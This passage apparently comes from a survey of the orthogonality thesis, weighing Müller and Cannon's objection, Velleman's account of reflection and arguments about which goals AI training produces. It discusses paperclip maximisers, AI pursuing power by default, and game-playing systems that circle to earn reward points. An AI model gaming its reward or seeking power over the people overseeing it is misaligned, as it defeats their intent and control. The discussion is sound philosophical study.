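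This defence assumes that only the machine's final goal can motivate it. A machine with Velleman's aim would have another source of motivation, so it might give up a goal that made no sense to it. That could have helped Müller and Cannon, but when the machine asks whether wanting paperclips makes sense, given its other motives and its history, it will find that it does. They need the machine to ask whether paperclips are worth wanting, and an aim at causal intelligibility doesn't require it to ask that.

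Velleman's theory may be more useful to Müller and Cannon's opponents. Müller and Cannon suggest that someone could rescue the argument by claiming that any goal is as good as any other, so that reflecting on goals is impossible. They complain that the argument's supporters have neither stated nor justified this assumption. Velleman makes a weaker claim, that agents can reflect on their goals and find fault with some of them, but by a standard that depends on the rest of their psychology. If he is right about reflection, a machine could have general intelligence, think carefully about its goals and keep wanting paperclips. Müller and Cannon would presumably object that reflection can also give people ethical insight, which is more than learning what fits their own psychology.

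Even if Müller and Cannon have shown that the argument fails, a paperclip maximiser could still be dangerous. They accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Which goals training will produce

The orthogonality thesis doesn't predict which goals real machines will have. Bostrom says in a note that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build. Armstrong thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats it similarly, as the claim that a very capable system won't necessarily care about human welfare or be averse to power.

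Some apparent objections to the orthogonality thesis are better understood as claims about likelihood. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they separate intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence inherently involves values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason not to expect evolution to produce a paperclip maximiser. It is a weaker reason to think engineers won't produce one, and it doesn't show that they couldn't. *Three types of constraints in the space of agents* accepts the thesis but suggests we are more likely to encounter a failed attempt at a helpful tool than a machine with an arbitrary goal like making paperclips.

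Dung finds some support for orthogonality in how engineers train current systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to behave in ways that earn it a reward, such as points in a video game. Engineers can train systems to be very good at earning almost any reward, even when doing so is pointless. Some video-game systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned them points, instead of playing as the designers intended. If the reward determines a system's final goal, as Dung suggests, systems can become highly skilled at pursuing all sorts of goals. But he leaves open whether engineers could use just any reward to train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If they couldn't, training a system to have such general abilities would somewhat limit which goals it could have.

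The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* gives a reason to expect some kinds of motivation to survive training better than others. The essay argues that rational people follow practices rather than pursue final goals. A mathematician tries to advance mathematics by doing good mathematics, and a kind person promotes kindness in kind ways. Their success reinforces the way of acting that led to it.

An agent that will use any means to reach its goal may strengthen something that later distorts the goal. The essay's example is a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and gives the police more money whenever they report finding an enemy. If this is right, machines that follow practices may be more stable than paperclip maximisers. But the essay doesn't claim that maximising agents are impossible, and it grants that they "may well be a natural type of agent".

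Velleman's hope that the aim of making sense will gradually favour morality could matter here too, because it is also a claim about what tends to happen. Applying it to machines would require evidence that training gives them a wish to understand themselves and that they depend on others to satisfy it.
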